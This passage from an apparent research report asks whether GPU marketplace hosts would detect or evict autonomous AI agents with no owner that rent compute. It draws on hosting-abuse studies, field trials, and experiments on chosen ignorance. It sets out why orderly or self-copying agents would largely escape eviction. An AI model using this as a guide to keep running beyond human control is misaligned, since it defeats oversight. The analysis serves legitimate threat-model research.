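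All four are costs to the provider itself. A provider has an incentive to prevent harm to outsiders only if they, or someone acting for them, can make it bear some of the cost. Van Eeten and Bauer found that market incentives improved security in some places and left outsiders to bear the cost in others. Interviewees may make their employers look better when they explain company decisions, so the Dutch company's internal messages are a useful check on these interviews.

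The messages strongly support the point about blacklisting. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists, first lists the offending address. If the provider does nothing, Spamhaus can list the neighbouring addresses and eventually the whole network. In December 2011 the company told a customer that it hadn't cared about the first listing, but Spamhaus had since listed all its addresses, and thousands of people couldn't send email. About 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports led to a notice, compared with 19% of spam reports overall. For control servers the figure was 84%, and those customers had six hours to fix the problem before the company suspended them.

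Relations with other networks also mattered. The company sent 93 notices after reports from Level 3, a network it exchanged traffic with and may have feared losing. It also took legal threats seriously, telling customers to act on complaints from BREIN, the Dutch copyright watchdog, because "we cannot afford problems with these people". NetResult, a commercial sender of copyright complaints, filed 126,085 reports, but these led to only four notices.

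Brand seems to have mattered little, since the company used three brand names in nine years. Its reputation was also hard to verify from outside. Bijmans and colleagues compared how it and three reputable Dutch hosts used internet addresses, and found that several supposed warning signs, such as short-lived blocks of addresses, were just as common among the reputable hosts.

From 2015 the company made customers who streamed copyrighted material put a takedown form on their own websites, so that complaints went straight to the customer and the company saved the cost of handling them. Total reports fell from almost 50,000 a month at the end of 2014 and settled at around 10,000. The economic model predicts this behaviour under knowledge-based liability.

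The company itself looked for only one kind of abuse, outgoing flooding attacks. Its monitoring flagged customers who sent out huge volumes of traffic, because the traffic slowed the network for everyone else. It waited for outsiders to report other abuse.

Government pressure also had some effect. The share of reports of child abuse images that led to a notice rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, as the Dutch justice ministry pressed hosts and the company set up an online form for takedown requests. The company still never terminated a customer over such reports, although the police once forced it to shut down a website.

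These records agree with interviews from 13 years before the raid, which suggests the motives are stable. The records end in 2020, before the EU's Digital Services Act required hosts to provide a reporting channel, so they can't show whether the Act has made hosts more responsive.

### Did hosting crime pay well?

A host might keep a harmful tenant because the tenant pays extra. The accounts of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host that Dutch and Thai police closed in May 2018, show unusually clearly how much extra. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analyses MaxiDed's database, which covers more than seven years.

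MaxiDed worked rather like a GPU marketplace and had no network of its own. Fourteen outside merchants offered servers they rented from ordinary hosting companies, while MaxiDed found the customers, took payment and kept 20% of each sale. It was moving towards cryptocurrency payments. For each server, merchants ticked boxes to show which of 12 kinds of abuse they would allow, from pirated films to forging the source of internet traffic.

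Of 6,782 paying customers, 66% bought at least one server that allowed abuse. This only roughly measures how many were harmful, because some of these buyers may have done nothing wrong and some of the others abused ordinary servers to save money. The host also advertised for harmful customers, so the figure can't be used to estimate their share on a GPU marketplace.

Customers paid surprisingly little extra for servers that allowed abuse. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month with abuse allowed and $95 without, a premium of 54%. For virtual servers, the prices were $35 and $25, a premium of 40%. Prices rose steeply only for the riskier kinds of abuse. The median price was $50 for servers that didn't allow abuse, $55 and $67 for the two mildest groups of abuse, $108 for the middle group, and $164 and $174 for the two riskiest.

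MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million and paid out $3.1 million to merchants and hosting companies. That left $280,618, or 8% of revenue, before the costs of staff, offices and equipment. MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing service, DepFile, which never paid for the $399,123 worth of servers it used. If DepFile had paid, MaxiDed would have made about $680,000, or roughly $92,000 a year, before those overheads. MaxiDed lost money in both 2017 and 2018.

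MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a major hub for child abuse material, which earned about $4.4 million in profit on revenue of $12.9 million. That was far more than they made from renting servers to other people's criminal services. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap servers for DepFile than as a business.

Competition probably kept the premium low. Merchants listed 14,931 packages that allowed abuse but sold only 3,066. Customers also paid in advance and got no refund if a hosting company cut them off, so they bore most of the risk and had little reason to pay more for protection. In one exchange, an administrator charged a customer a $300 "abuse fee" to restore a server that had gone down after complaints.

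MaxiDed is a single firm that the police caught, and its accounts don't show what the merchants or the hosting companies kept. Still, the accounts give little support to the common idea that hosts tolerate crime because it is lucrative. At MaxiDed's 54% premium, a host would earn an extra $3,110 a month on the machine in the worked example. An orderly ownerless agent would have no reason to pay that, because it can rent at the ordinary price. If most hosts started evicting such agents, the rest could charge more, but MaxiDed's experience suggests that competition would soon reduce the premium.

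The 394 hosting companies that supplied MaxiDed's merchants resemble GPU hosts more closely than MaxiDed does. Nearly all were ordinary businesses, and they rented through a middleman to people they didn't know. Most servers that allowed abuse ran until the lease expired or beyond. About 20% went offline early, compared with 16% of other servers. Customers with riskier plans took shorter leases (a median of 31 days in the riskiest group, against 91 for ordinary servers), so the daily risk of a shutdown differed by more than these figures imply.

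One reason is that the hosting companies seldom got a warning. MaxiDed's customers used 985 internet addresses in 2016. Noroozian and colleagues checked them against several lists of abusive addresses, and no list contained more than 85 of them.

### How far this applies to GPU hosts

Web hosts acted mainly when an outsider kept complaining or when a customer's behaviour hurt the host's own business. An orderly GPU tenant gives its host neither reason to act, and both reasons are weaker for GPU hosts than for web hosts.

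The biggest difference between web hosting and GPU hosting is how visible the abuse is. A phishing site has to be public to work, so its victims, the imitated bank and researchers can all find its address. A program on a rented GPU can fetch its work from elsewhere and send back the results without running a public website. If it sends fraudulent messages through a commercial email service, the victims' complaints will probably go to that service. The GPU host would learn of the fraud only if somebody traced the messages past the email service to the GPU.

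Of the sites Moore and Clayton studied, the illegal pharmacies are most like an orderly agent, because they had willing buyers and almost nobody tried to remove them. They stayed up for eight weeks on average, even though they advertised through spam.

Blacklisting is also a weaker threat to GPU hosts. It hurt the Dutch company because its other customers needed to send email, but few GPU tenants need to send email from their host's address. A home host could still lose all its leases at once if its internet provider cut it off. Akash's example script for closing unwanted leases is consistent with this risk, since both programs listed in it resell a host's internet connection. A tenant that only runs a language model uses very little bandwidth.

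A small host can investigate complaints more easily than a large one, but it risks a larger share of its income by evicting a tenant. The Dutch company received an average of about 390 abuse reports a day, and fewer than five people dealt with its customers. Its staff filed many of the reports in folders labelled "Ignore". An Akash host had about ten active leases on average in early 2026, so its owner could easily read every complaint. But evicting one of ten tenants puts about a tenth of the host's income at risk, while the Dutch company had some 16,000 registered customers and would have lost very little by evicting one.

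Small hosts may also see too little abuse to learn what it looks like. The Internet Society compared 2021 and 2025 data on blacklisted domains and found that the malicious ones were spread across many cloud companies instead of concentrated at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that far fewer of them kept all their infrastructure in the cloud, perhaps to avoid detection. MaxiDed's merchants spread their servers over hundreds of companies, so each company saw only a small part of the abuse.

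Higher rents make it easier for a GPU host to pay for an investigation. The median MaxiDed server offered without permission for abuse cost $50 a month, so one hour of a technician's time at $50 would have used up a month's rent. An RTX 4090 rented at the May 2026 median brings in $677 a month, and the same hour would take 7% of that.

Evicting a tenant costs more for the same reason. Five empty days would lose the owner of that card $113, compared with about $8 for the $50 server. The host would save very little during those days because it has already bought the card. The card earns $22.56 a day in rent and uses about $1.60 of electricity, running at its full 450 watts at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. A MaxiDed merchant who lost a customer could stop renting the server from the hosting company, and so lost only the mark-up.

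## Field trials: hosts and landlords under pressure

Records of complaints can't show what a host would have done if nobody had complained. Researchers can find out by staging the abuse themselves or by choosing at random which owners to warn. Four teams have tried this with web hosts, and two researchers worked with the San Diego police to try it on landlords whose tenants sold drugs. Of the five trials, only the San Diego one involved owners who had serious rent to lose by acting and a lawsuit to fear if they didn't.

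### Twenty-five days without a complaint

Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon (2013), in *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites*, rented accounts at 22 web hosts, 12 of them among the world's most popular and ten of them regional. They planned five accounts at each host and made each one look hacked in a different way:

- Every hour, an attacker appeared to steal credit card numbers from an online shop.
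- An attacker broke into a shop and added code to its home page that looked as if it would infect visitors.
- A shop's site held a copy of a fake Bank of America page, and simulated victims typed in their details four times an hour.
- A disguised program tried to contact a control server every hour, as a hijacked computer does.
- Two well-known malicious files sat on the account's disk.

The researchers made sure none of this could hurt anyone. They also checked beforehand that free security tools would catch four of the attacks and that a simple firewall rule would stop the fifth.

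For 25 days nobody complained, and only one of the 22 hosts told its customer that anything was wrong. On day 17, it reported one of the two malicious files but not the other. With a sample this small, the true share of such hosts that notice could be as high as 23%, but even that is low for attacks this obvious.

The hosts were better at blocking the disguised program than at noticing it. Eighteen stopped it, either by disabling a function it needed or by closing the port it used. None told the customer that something on the account had tried to connect every hour for weeks. A host has to set up a standing rule only once, whereas following up each alert takes staff time.

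Paying for outside monitoring didn't help much. Canali and colleagues also bought six website monitoring services, costing up to $30 a month. None emailed the customer about any of the attacks. One listed a malicious file as suspicious, but only on a web page that the customer would have had to visit. It also flagged an infected page, but only after the researchers had reported the page to public blacklists. In an earlier variant of the worked example, a poor check caught 30% of harmful tenants, which looks high given these results.

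Seven of the 12 popular hosts asked for identity documents and a copy of the payment card at sign-up for at least one account. Only one of the ten regional hosts blocked a registration, perhaps because the others feared losing customers. The popular hosts probably worried about fraud, since a bank can reverse a card payment. A GPU host that takes rent from a locked cryptocurrency deposit doesn't face that risk, so it has less reason to check who a tenant is.

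### Real and false complaints

From day 25, Canali and colleagues posed as ordinary internet users and emailed each host a daily complaint about the phishing page and the malicious files. Half of the hosts never replied, and seven of the other 11 answered within a day. Five hosts suspended an account, four deleted files and three closed accounts, with some doing more than one. Another host threatened to suspend the account unless the customer cleaned it up, then did nothing.

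The researchers also complained to 19 of the hosts about clean websites, saying the content was offensive or the page was a phishing scam. One host suspended the account the same day. Another deleted the whole site, and a third disabled the home page and a photograph as malicious files. Two more threatened the customer but didn't follow through. Two of these five hosts had ignored the genuine complaints.

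False complaints are especially dangerous for an ownerless agent, because it has no person to answer them. Hosts that suspended an account usually wanted the customer to change the passwords and confirm that the site was clean. An agent might manage both, but one regional host also asked for a copy of the customer's identity card.

This trial had no control group, and it covered cheap accounts, typically around $10 a month. The customers also appeared to have been hacked, so a host could help them by removing the files and still keep their business. A host that finds a harmful GPU tenant usually has to choose between evicting the tenant and keeping the rent.

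### Does a better complaint get a better result?

Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, used reports from the public to StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malicious software. Over two months in autumn 2011, they sent detailed notices about some of the infected websites, minimal notices about others and none about the rest.

After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with no notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%, so the gap had hardly changed, and about three in four of the clean-ups in the detailed group would probably have happened by then anyway. Minimal notices worked about as well as none. A second notice from a different source added nothing.

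A detailed notice might work because it makes the problem easier to check, or because it makes it harder for the recipient to deny knowing about it. The trial can't separate the two explanations, but the first seems likelier because the owner of a hacked site already wants it clean. A host that would rather keep a harmful tenant might respond only because the notice makes it harder to deny knowing.

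Other evidence that detail matters is weaker. *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on the messaging service Telegram, compares publishers that wanted reports with supporting context to those that wanted only links. Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of the reported posts for the first group and 12.7% for the second. But only three of the 14 publishers' teams that responded preferred bare links, and they may have differed in other ways. Google's *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites* reports that site owners cleaned up 62% faster when Google emailed them samples of the harmful pages with advice. Google also notified these owners sooner, which may explain part of the gain.

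Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether the sender of an abuse report affects cleanup. From December 2014 to February 2015 they tracked 486 websites infected by Asprox, a network of hijacked computers. For half of the sites, they sent no notice. For each of the others, they sent the same detailed report to the host and the site's owner from one of three addresses: an individual's Gmail account, Delft University of Technology or StopBadware. The criminals changed their methods partway through, so the table shows two campaigns.

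| Sender | Sites, first campaign | Clean after 16 days | Sites, second campaign | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Individual | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Notices clearly helped in both campaigns. Notices from StopBadware worked best in the first, but each group had about 20 sites, so the differences between senders could easily be due to chance. Those differences almost disappeared in the second campaign.

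The share of notified sites that were clean after 16 days fell from about 72% in the first campaign to 47% in the second. Çetin and colleagues think the second kind of infection was harder for hosts to find and confirm. The researchers couldn't assign sites to campaigns at random, so other changes may have contributed.

The host seems to have mattered more than the sender. All 14 infected sites on the American company InMotion's networks were clean after 16 days, compared with about eight of the 38 at the French company OVH. Both figures include sites that the researchers didn't report.

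Çetin and colleagues point out that none of these reports threatened a penalty. The trial therefore shows that a respected name alone adds little, which is compatible with the power that the blacklist publisher Spamhaus had over the Dutch hosting company. Çetin and colleagues also describe a study in which Tang and others published rankings of the networks that sent the most spam. Spam from the publicly ranked networks fell by 15.9% compared with networks whose results were withheld.

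Reports reached hosts much more reliably than site owners. Of the 240 reports to site owners, 173 bounced, mostly because the address didn't exist, while only one report to a host bounced. A home GPU host is harder to reach, since its IP address usually identifies only its internet provider.

A later study, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024), confirmed the basic effect with a control group. Researchers sent 1,522 emails about malicious PDF files, and the notified hosts removed significantly more of the files than the control group did. A few hosts with many files may have acted at once, while a larger number with only a few files took longer. If so, small GPU hosts might also be slow to respond.

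### Landlords with model tenants

Most hosts in the web trials could clean up without losing a customer, but the landlords studied in *Reducing Crime and Drug Dealing by Improving Place Management* (Eck and Wartell, 1997) usually had to lose a tenant. The study followed 121 rental homes in San Diego where police had just acted against drug dealing, mostly through raids, between June and November 1993. It excluded homes that the dealer owned.

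These landlords had a lot in common with GPU hosts. About three quarters were individuals, and 80% of the properties had no owner or manager living on site. Half of the landlords said the rent only just covered their costs or fell short. Nearly three quarters said it was very or extremely important to keep every unit let all year.

The landlords also knew little about their tenants. None had checked the criminal record of the person whose home the police raided, and a quarter had made no checks at all. But 74% said the dealer paid on time, and most dealers paid in cash. Eck and Wartell concluded that the dealers looked like "model tenants" from the owner's point of view.

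The dealers weren't especially visible to their neighbours either. In the three months before the trial, residents complained to the police about drugs at only a third of the properties. More than 70% of the landlords said they knew of no complaints from neighbours.

Eck and Wartell randomly divided the properties into three groups:

- **Control (42 properties).** The police took no further action.
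- **Letter (42).** The police told the landlord what had happened and offered help. They also warned that if dealing continued, the city could sue, close the property for up to a year and seek a fine of up to $25,000.
- **Meeting (37).** The police sent a more strongly worded letter and then arranged to meet the landlord at the property. A detective, usually with a building inspector, went over the legal consequences and helped draw up a plan to keep dealers out.

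Both groups received a legal threat, though the entry in the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Micro Places*, a guide to policing research, mentions one only for the meeting group. The trial therefore compares a written warning with one that a detective delivered in person and followed up. It can't show how much of the difference came from fear and how much from practical help.

### After the detective's visit

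The table shows the main results. Events are arrests, reported crimes and residents' drug complaints.

| | Control | Letter | Meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealers with a lease whom the landlord evicted | 11 of 30 (37%) | 13 of 29 (45%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Dealers who had left by the time of the interview | 21 of 31 (68%) | 21 of 27 (78%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Events per property, three months before | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.97 |
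| Events per property, first six months after | 2.95 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Events per property, next six months | 1.36 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Reported crimes per property, 30 months after | 5.05 | 3.31 | 3.03 |

The meeting raised the eviction rate by 28 percentage points over doing nothing, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. The letter raised the rate by eight points, which could easily be chance. Half of the landlords who got only the letter contacted the police, but just one of them went on to a meeting.

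The second row weakens the result, because dealers were no more likely to have left after a meeting than with no follow-up. Many dealers evidently left on their own after a raid, so the police may have affected how dealers left more than whether they left. Landlords also reported the eviction figures themselves, and those who had met a detective who could start a lawsuit had the most reason to report an eviction.

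The effect on crime is also uncertain. In the first three months, none of the 18 comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Over six months, properties in the meeting group had 58% fewer events than the control group, but the control properties later improved too. Over 30 months, the difference in reported crime between the control group and the other two groups combined was barely significant. The letter group, which had started with fewer events, had nearly as few as the meeting group despite evicting far fewer dealers, so evictions can't be the whole explanation.

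The threat did little to make landlords watch for the next dealer. Only four of the 37 in the meeting group changed how they managed the property, according to the police log. Most were willing to remove the tenant the police had pointed out, though eight of the 23 whose dealer held the lease didn't evict even after the meeting. In the control group, more than a third evicted with no pressure beyond the raid.

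### Replications and critics

Eck and Wartell cite three other studies in which pressure on the owners of problem properties seemed to work. Two were in Oakland, California, one of them randomised, and the third was in St Louis. A fourth study, in Cook County, Illinois, found no change in the amount of drug dealing that residents perceived, which Eck and Wartell attribute to its weaker design. Nobody seems to have repeated the San Diego trial. *Program Profile* (2024), an evidence summary, rates the police programme "effective" on the basis of one study.

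Critics complained that such programmes unfairly hold landlords responsible for what their tenants do. The programmes can also harm tenants. In 30 of the San Diego cases, the leaseholder wasn't the dealer, and landlords evicted 13 of these leaseholders. They evicted three of the nine whose landlords had a meeting and four of the nine whose landlords had no follow-up, so the meetings don't seem to have caused more of these evictions, although the numbers are tiny. The trial measured crime, drug dealing and landlords' actions, but not what happened to the people who lost their homes, so it can't show whether the evictions did more good than harm.

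### Why the landlord trial may not carry over

The penalties San Diego landlords faced were large compared with the cost of evicting a tenant. For the host in the worked example, the same penalties would mean $70,080 in lost rent from a year's closure and a fine of up to $25,000, for a total of $95,080. Evicting the tenant costs $960, so a host that knew its tenant was harmful would do better to evict if it saw more than about a 1% chance of paying that total.

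GPU hosts have less reason than San Diego's landlords to believe such a threat. The landlords owned fixed buildings in a city with one police force, 90% of them lived within 50 miles, and two officers ran the whole programme. Hosts on a marketplace may be in dozens of countries, and a customer on Vast.ai may learn little more about a host than its country. A marketplace could identify hosts more easily than police could, but it earns money from the same leases.

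Drug dealing also costs a landlord money in ways that a GPU tenant's misconduct usually doesn't. Eck and Wartell expected police pressure to matter least where housing demand was strong, because landlords there would remove dealers unprompted to keep their properties attractive. They expected owners in very weak markets to see little point in cooperating. GPU tenants rarely know who else is renting from the same host, so a harmful tenant won't drive the others away. High demand makes eviction cheaper for a GPU host, but it doesn't give the host a landlord's extra reason to evict.

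All five trials also began with a wrong that someone could demonstrate. The San Diego police found drugs at 97% of the properties, and the web researchers could point to a particular malicious file or page. If an agent has no owner but behaves well, a complainant could say only that nobody is in charge of it, and the host can't confirm that by examining its machine. Hosts cleaned up fewer Asprox sites when the infection was harder to confirm, and Vasek and Moore found that notices with little detail had almost no effect.

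## Laboratory experiments on profit, ignorance and conscience

A host that evicts an orderly ownerless agent will probably do so out of conscience, since nobody is likely to complain about the agent. But conscience can also keep a host from investigating, if the host mainly wants to avoid knowingly doing wrong. For about two decades, economists have run experiments in which people choose between money for themselves and a stranger's welfare, and the results suggest that many people prefer not to find out whether their choice will hurt the stranger.

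### Choosing not to know

The best-known experiment on chosen ignorance is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007). In the basic version, one participant chooses between two payouts for themselves and a stranger. Option A pays the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B pays each of them $5. About three quarters of the participants making the choice picked B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more.

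In the hidden-information version, A still paid the decider $6 and B still paid $5. A coin toss had already settled what the stranger would get:

| Result of the toss | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Decider $6, stranger $1 | Decider $5, stranger $5 |
| No conflict | Decider $6, stranger $5 | Decider $5, stranger $1 |

The decider could click a button to see the result for free. Anyone who cared about the stranger had an obvious reason to click, but 44% didn't. When there was a conflict, fewer than four in ten deciders chose B, even though the payoffs were the same as in the basic version.

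Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version with two deciders. The stranger got the bad outcome only if both chose selfishly, so either could have prevented it. Each was still much more likely to choose selfishly than someone deciding alone.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the hidden-information test with a double-blind design, partly to rule out other explanations, and confirmed the result. Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone received it.

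Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how ignorance affects generosity. Suppose people who choose to look behave as they would have if they had simply been told. The whole drop then comes from the 40% who don't look, so about 39% of that group would have been generous if told, and the rest would have taken the money anyway.

A GPU host has better excuses for not looking than these participants had. They could get a definite answer by pressing a free button, whereas reading a manifest takes time and doesn't show whether anyone is in charge. The experimenters also made everyone choose, but a host's software bids for tenants automatically, so the host may never consider whether to look. The share of hosts who don't look is therefore probably well above 40%. Evicting the tenant in the worked example also costs $960, compared with the dollar it cost to be generous in the basic version of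 the experiment.

### Do markets make people less moral?

Hosts sell in a market, and some economists think markets themselves weaken moral restraint. Falk and Szech (2013) tested this in *Morals and Markets* with surplus mice from animal research that would normally have been killed. Participants watched a video of mice dying in gas and then chose between €10 and saving one mouse. The researchers bought and cared for the mice that participants spared.

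Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the sellers, 72% accepted €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% did, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. One reason Falk and Szech gave, quoted in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), is that traders tell themselves, "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

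Breyer and Weimann (2013) disputed Falk and Szech's conclusion almost at once, arguing in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the data supported the opposite one. A later objection to the design was that people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had played ten rounds and Falk and Szech had counted each seller's lowest price across all ten.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or let the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Of 62 other students, 61 expected most people to call taking the money inappropriate. The table shows the share of participants willing to accept 10 francs or less instead of the donation.

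| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition had a large effect, while the market had almost none. Some of the repetition effect comes from counting each person's lowest price, since people have ten chances to give in over ten rounds. But when Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, a gap of about 15 percentage points between one round and ten remained.

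About 40% of those who decided alone for ten rounds named the same price every time. Among the rest, 89.5% would have accepted 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 42% would have in their most generous round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good choice as a licence for a worse one later.

Wavering could make a host more likely to evict. The students could give up the donation in any round, but a host can evict a given tenant only once, and the eviction is final. A host that changes its mind from day to day therefore loses the tenant on the first day it acts on its conscience. But the students had to choose again in every round, while a host that never thinks about the matter keeps the tenant.

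Bartling and colleagues leave open the possibility that markets affect morals. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, describes an earlier experiment by Bartling, Weber and Yao in which Swiss consumers chose a fair product 14 percentage points more often when deciding individually than in a market. The difference wasn't significant in every analysis, and fair and unfair products both continued to sell. Ziegler and colleagues also gave people who decided alone as many rounds as the traders, and still found that ordinary markets partly eroded morals. Markets as such therefore seem to have a real but modest effect, which becomes much larger when no single trader can prevent the harm.

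### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Ziegler and colleagues built three markets in which each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In the one-unit market, each person could trade once. In the three-unit market, each person could trade three times, but a refusal still reduced the total number of trades. In the unrestricted market, any one trader could have made all the trades alone, so refusing did not reduce the total.

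In the one-unit market, 16% of people tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cost the charity much more. The share was 32% in the three-unit market and 83% in the unrestricted market. Total trade in the unrestricted market was about what economists would expect from people who didn't care about the vaccines.

The traders rated trading about equally inappropriate after all three markets, so their view of right and wrong hadn't changed, and most people in the unrestricted market were doing something they thought others would condemn. A few ruthless traders can't explain the result either, because a market made up only of people with middling moral preferences did just as badly. People also traded more when the researchers led them to believe that others were trading.

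Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, found a similar effect without a market. In groups of eight, all eight mice died if at least one person chose the money. More people chose the money in these groups than when each person decided the fate of one mouse.

A GPU marketplace with spare capacity is much like the unrestricted market. Akash had about 130 idle GPUs in June 2026, so a host could reasonably expect an evicted agent that needs one GPU to find another host. In a shortage, eviction is more likely to matter. A glut already makes eviction expensive, and it also gives the host a better excuse not to evict.

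A clear social norm might defeat the excuse that somebody else would step in, but the evidence conflicts. An early version of Bartling and Özdemir's study, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people didn't use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could step in. The published version (2023) is more cautious and calls the data consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, most people broke an existing norm.

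The disagreement matters for a host that discovers a phishing gang, because nearly everybody condemns phishing. It matters much less when the tenant is a well-behaved agent with no owner. People have had little occasion to form a norm about renting computers to such agents, so both studies suggest that the excuse would work in that case.

### The empty seat and the idle GPU

Another excuse for hosts is that evicting a tenant leaves a good machine idle. Danzer and Holzmann tested a similar excuse in early 2025 on 2,414 adults chosen to represent the German population, so their results depend less on students than those of most of this research. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports the results.

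Participants chose between a cheaper product with higher carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions. The pairs were two cotton shirts, apples from New Zealand or Germany, and a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. For one participant in five, the researchers carried out one of the three choices. They paid the price difference to those who had picked the cheaper option and funded an equivalent cut in emissions for those who had picked the more expensive one.

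Some participants read that somebody else might buy the cheap product if they didn't. Others read that it might go to waste, such as when a plane seat stays empty. A third group read only neutral facts, and a control group read nothing extra. Both excuses led to more selfish choices than in the control group, but only the waste excuse led to significantly more than the neutral facts did. One to two weeks later, the waste excuse still had an effect on two of the three choices.

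Reading an excuse also made participants find the selfish choice more acceptable and the considerate choice less so. They overestimated how many others chose selfishly by 11 to 23 percentage points, but telling them the true figure didn't weaken the waste excuse.

An idle GPU is like the empty seat, because the host has already bought the card. With half the machines on a marketplace unused, a host might even see eviction as wasteful. An idle card uses less electricity, so the waste is smaller than it looks, but that is also true of most things people dislike wasting.

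### What eviction achieves if the agent moves

A host's argument that someone else will take the tenant is sometimes true. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent that can copy itself survives as long as it starts new copies faster than hosts shut them down, so one eviction does little unless many other hosts also evict. The argument is false for an agent that can't move, but a host usually can't tell which kind of agent it has.

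Suppose an ownerless agent has a 2% chance of doing serious harm and evicting it costs $960, as in the worked example. If eviction always stops the agent, a host that evicts such agents without investigating them pays $48,000 for each harmful one it stops. If nine in ten evicted agents find another host, the cost rises to $480,000. A host that wants to prevent harm could easily find better uses for the money.

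A host that only wants to avoid complicity needn't care where the agent goes next. But it also has the strongest reason not to investigate, so it may never discover that the tenant has no owner. Neither this host nor one that does care where the agent goes is likely to evict it unless the host learns about the agent by accident.

In the experiments, the selfish choice also had a definite victim, such as a mouse or a patient, or at least one that participants could discover by clicking a button. An orderly agent may never harm anyone. The people most certain to lose from an eviction are the agent's clients, who may be waiting for work, and perhaps an heir whose wallet keys are on the machine. A thoughtful host could have good reasons to leave such a tenant alone.

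A less thoughtful host could also keep the tenant, using the uncertainty as an excuse. Holzmann cites earlier experiments in which people used risk and ambiguity to justify selfish choices. An outsider could not tell which kind of host had kept the tenant.

### Hosts who refuse on principle, and hosts who won't refuse anyone

Anecdotal evidence suggests that some people in the hosting business object to turning customers away, while others want to choose whom they serve. In AlphaGrowth's *Cosmos Club with Akash Network* (2022), a recorded online discussion, an Akash representative told listeners that users were "immune from being deplatformed" and called freedom and privacy fundamental rights. The German company Hetzner had recently shut down machines that helped run the Solana blockchain. The representative saw Hetzner's power to do this to paying customers as the reason Akash existed.

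When asked about child abuse material, the same representative described plans for a content moderation service that would look for illegal content. He said Akash wouldn't dictate or even recommend the rules, because the community would write them. The network's content moderation working group first met six weeks later. He was promoting Akash and wasn't speaking as a host, but his answers combine a strong dislike of deplatforming with a willingness to remove illegal content. Neither principle would justify evicting an ownerless agent that breaks no law.

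Some Akash hosts seem to have wanted more control than that. But when the Praetor developers asked for money to build filters in 2023, they complained about what tenants were running and didn't mention tenants without owners. At the other extreme, CyberBunker's operators had an ideology, but they also sold protection from complaints, so it's hard to separate their principles from their income.

Volunteers who run exit relays for Tor, an anonymity network, are a cleaner comparison because they collect no rent. An exit relay passes strangers' traffic on to the open internet, so the volunteer receives the complaints about it. People who put up with this for the sake of privacy or free expression show that someone can hold to a principle against refusing anyone without profiting from it. Even so, Tor's default settings for exit relays block the port most associated with spam, which refuses one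 kind of traffic without requiring the volunteer to judge any sender.

Another of Holzmann's experiments suggests how common such reluctance might be. Participants said how they would like to split €2 between a private payment and a donation to cut emissions, then chose whether to impose that split or leave the choice free. They were most willing to bind themselves and least willing to bind another person. How much they valued freedom of choice predicted their decisions, but whether they expected others to disagree with them was not a consistent predictor.

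A host with that attitude may leave a tenant alone even if it dislikes what the tenant is doing. But nobody is currently in charge of an ownerless agent, so evicting one would not restrict an operator's freedom. A host that opposes censorship to protect people could therefore evict the agent without contradicting itself. It would first have to ask who was behind the tenant, and hosts who value privacy that much are probably the least likely to ask.

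## Recorded cases of AI agents as compute customers

Web hosts, landlords and laboratory volunteers are only analogies for GPU hosts, but there are also a handful of documented cases of real AI agents running on rented or company-owned computers. For each case, it helps to ask who noticed the agent, who paid for the computing and who could stop it. No account describes an independent host evicting an agent that was paying for its own computing.

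### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, an artist and AI researcher, created the chatbot Truth Terminal as performance art. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) dates its debut to 17 June 2024. It ran its own Twitter account, posted absurd and provocative messages, and asked the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for money, and he sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Fans then launched GOAT, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke and bought mainly for speculation), whose total value peaked at about $1 billion. Truth Terminal ended up controlling millions of dollars' worth of tokens.

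Truth Terminal was unlikely to have trouble paying rent. Andreessen's gift alone would have paid for 260 days on the four-GPU machine in the worked example. But Hu and colleagues don't say whose machines Truth Terminal ran on, and there is no known report of a host objecting to it or anyone shutting it down.

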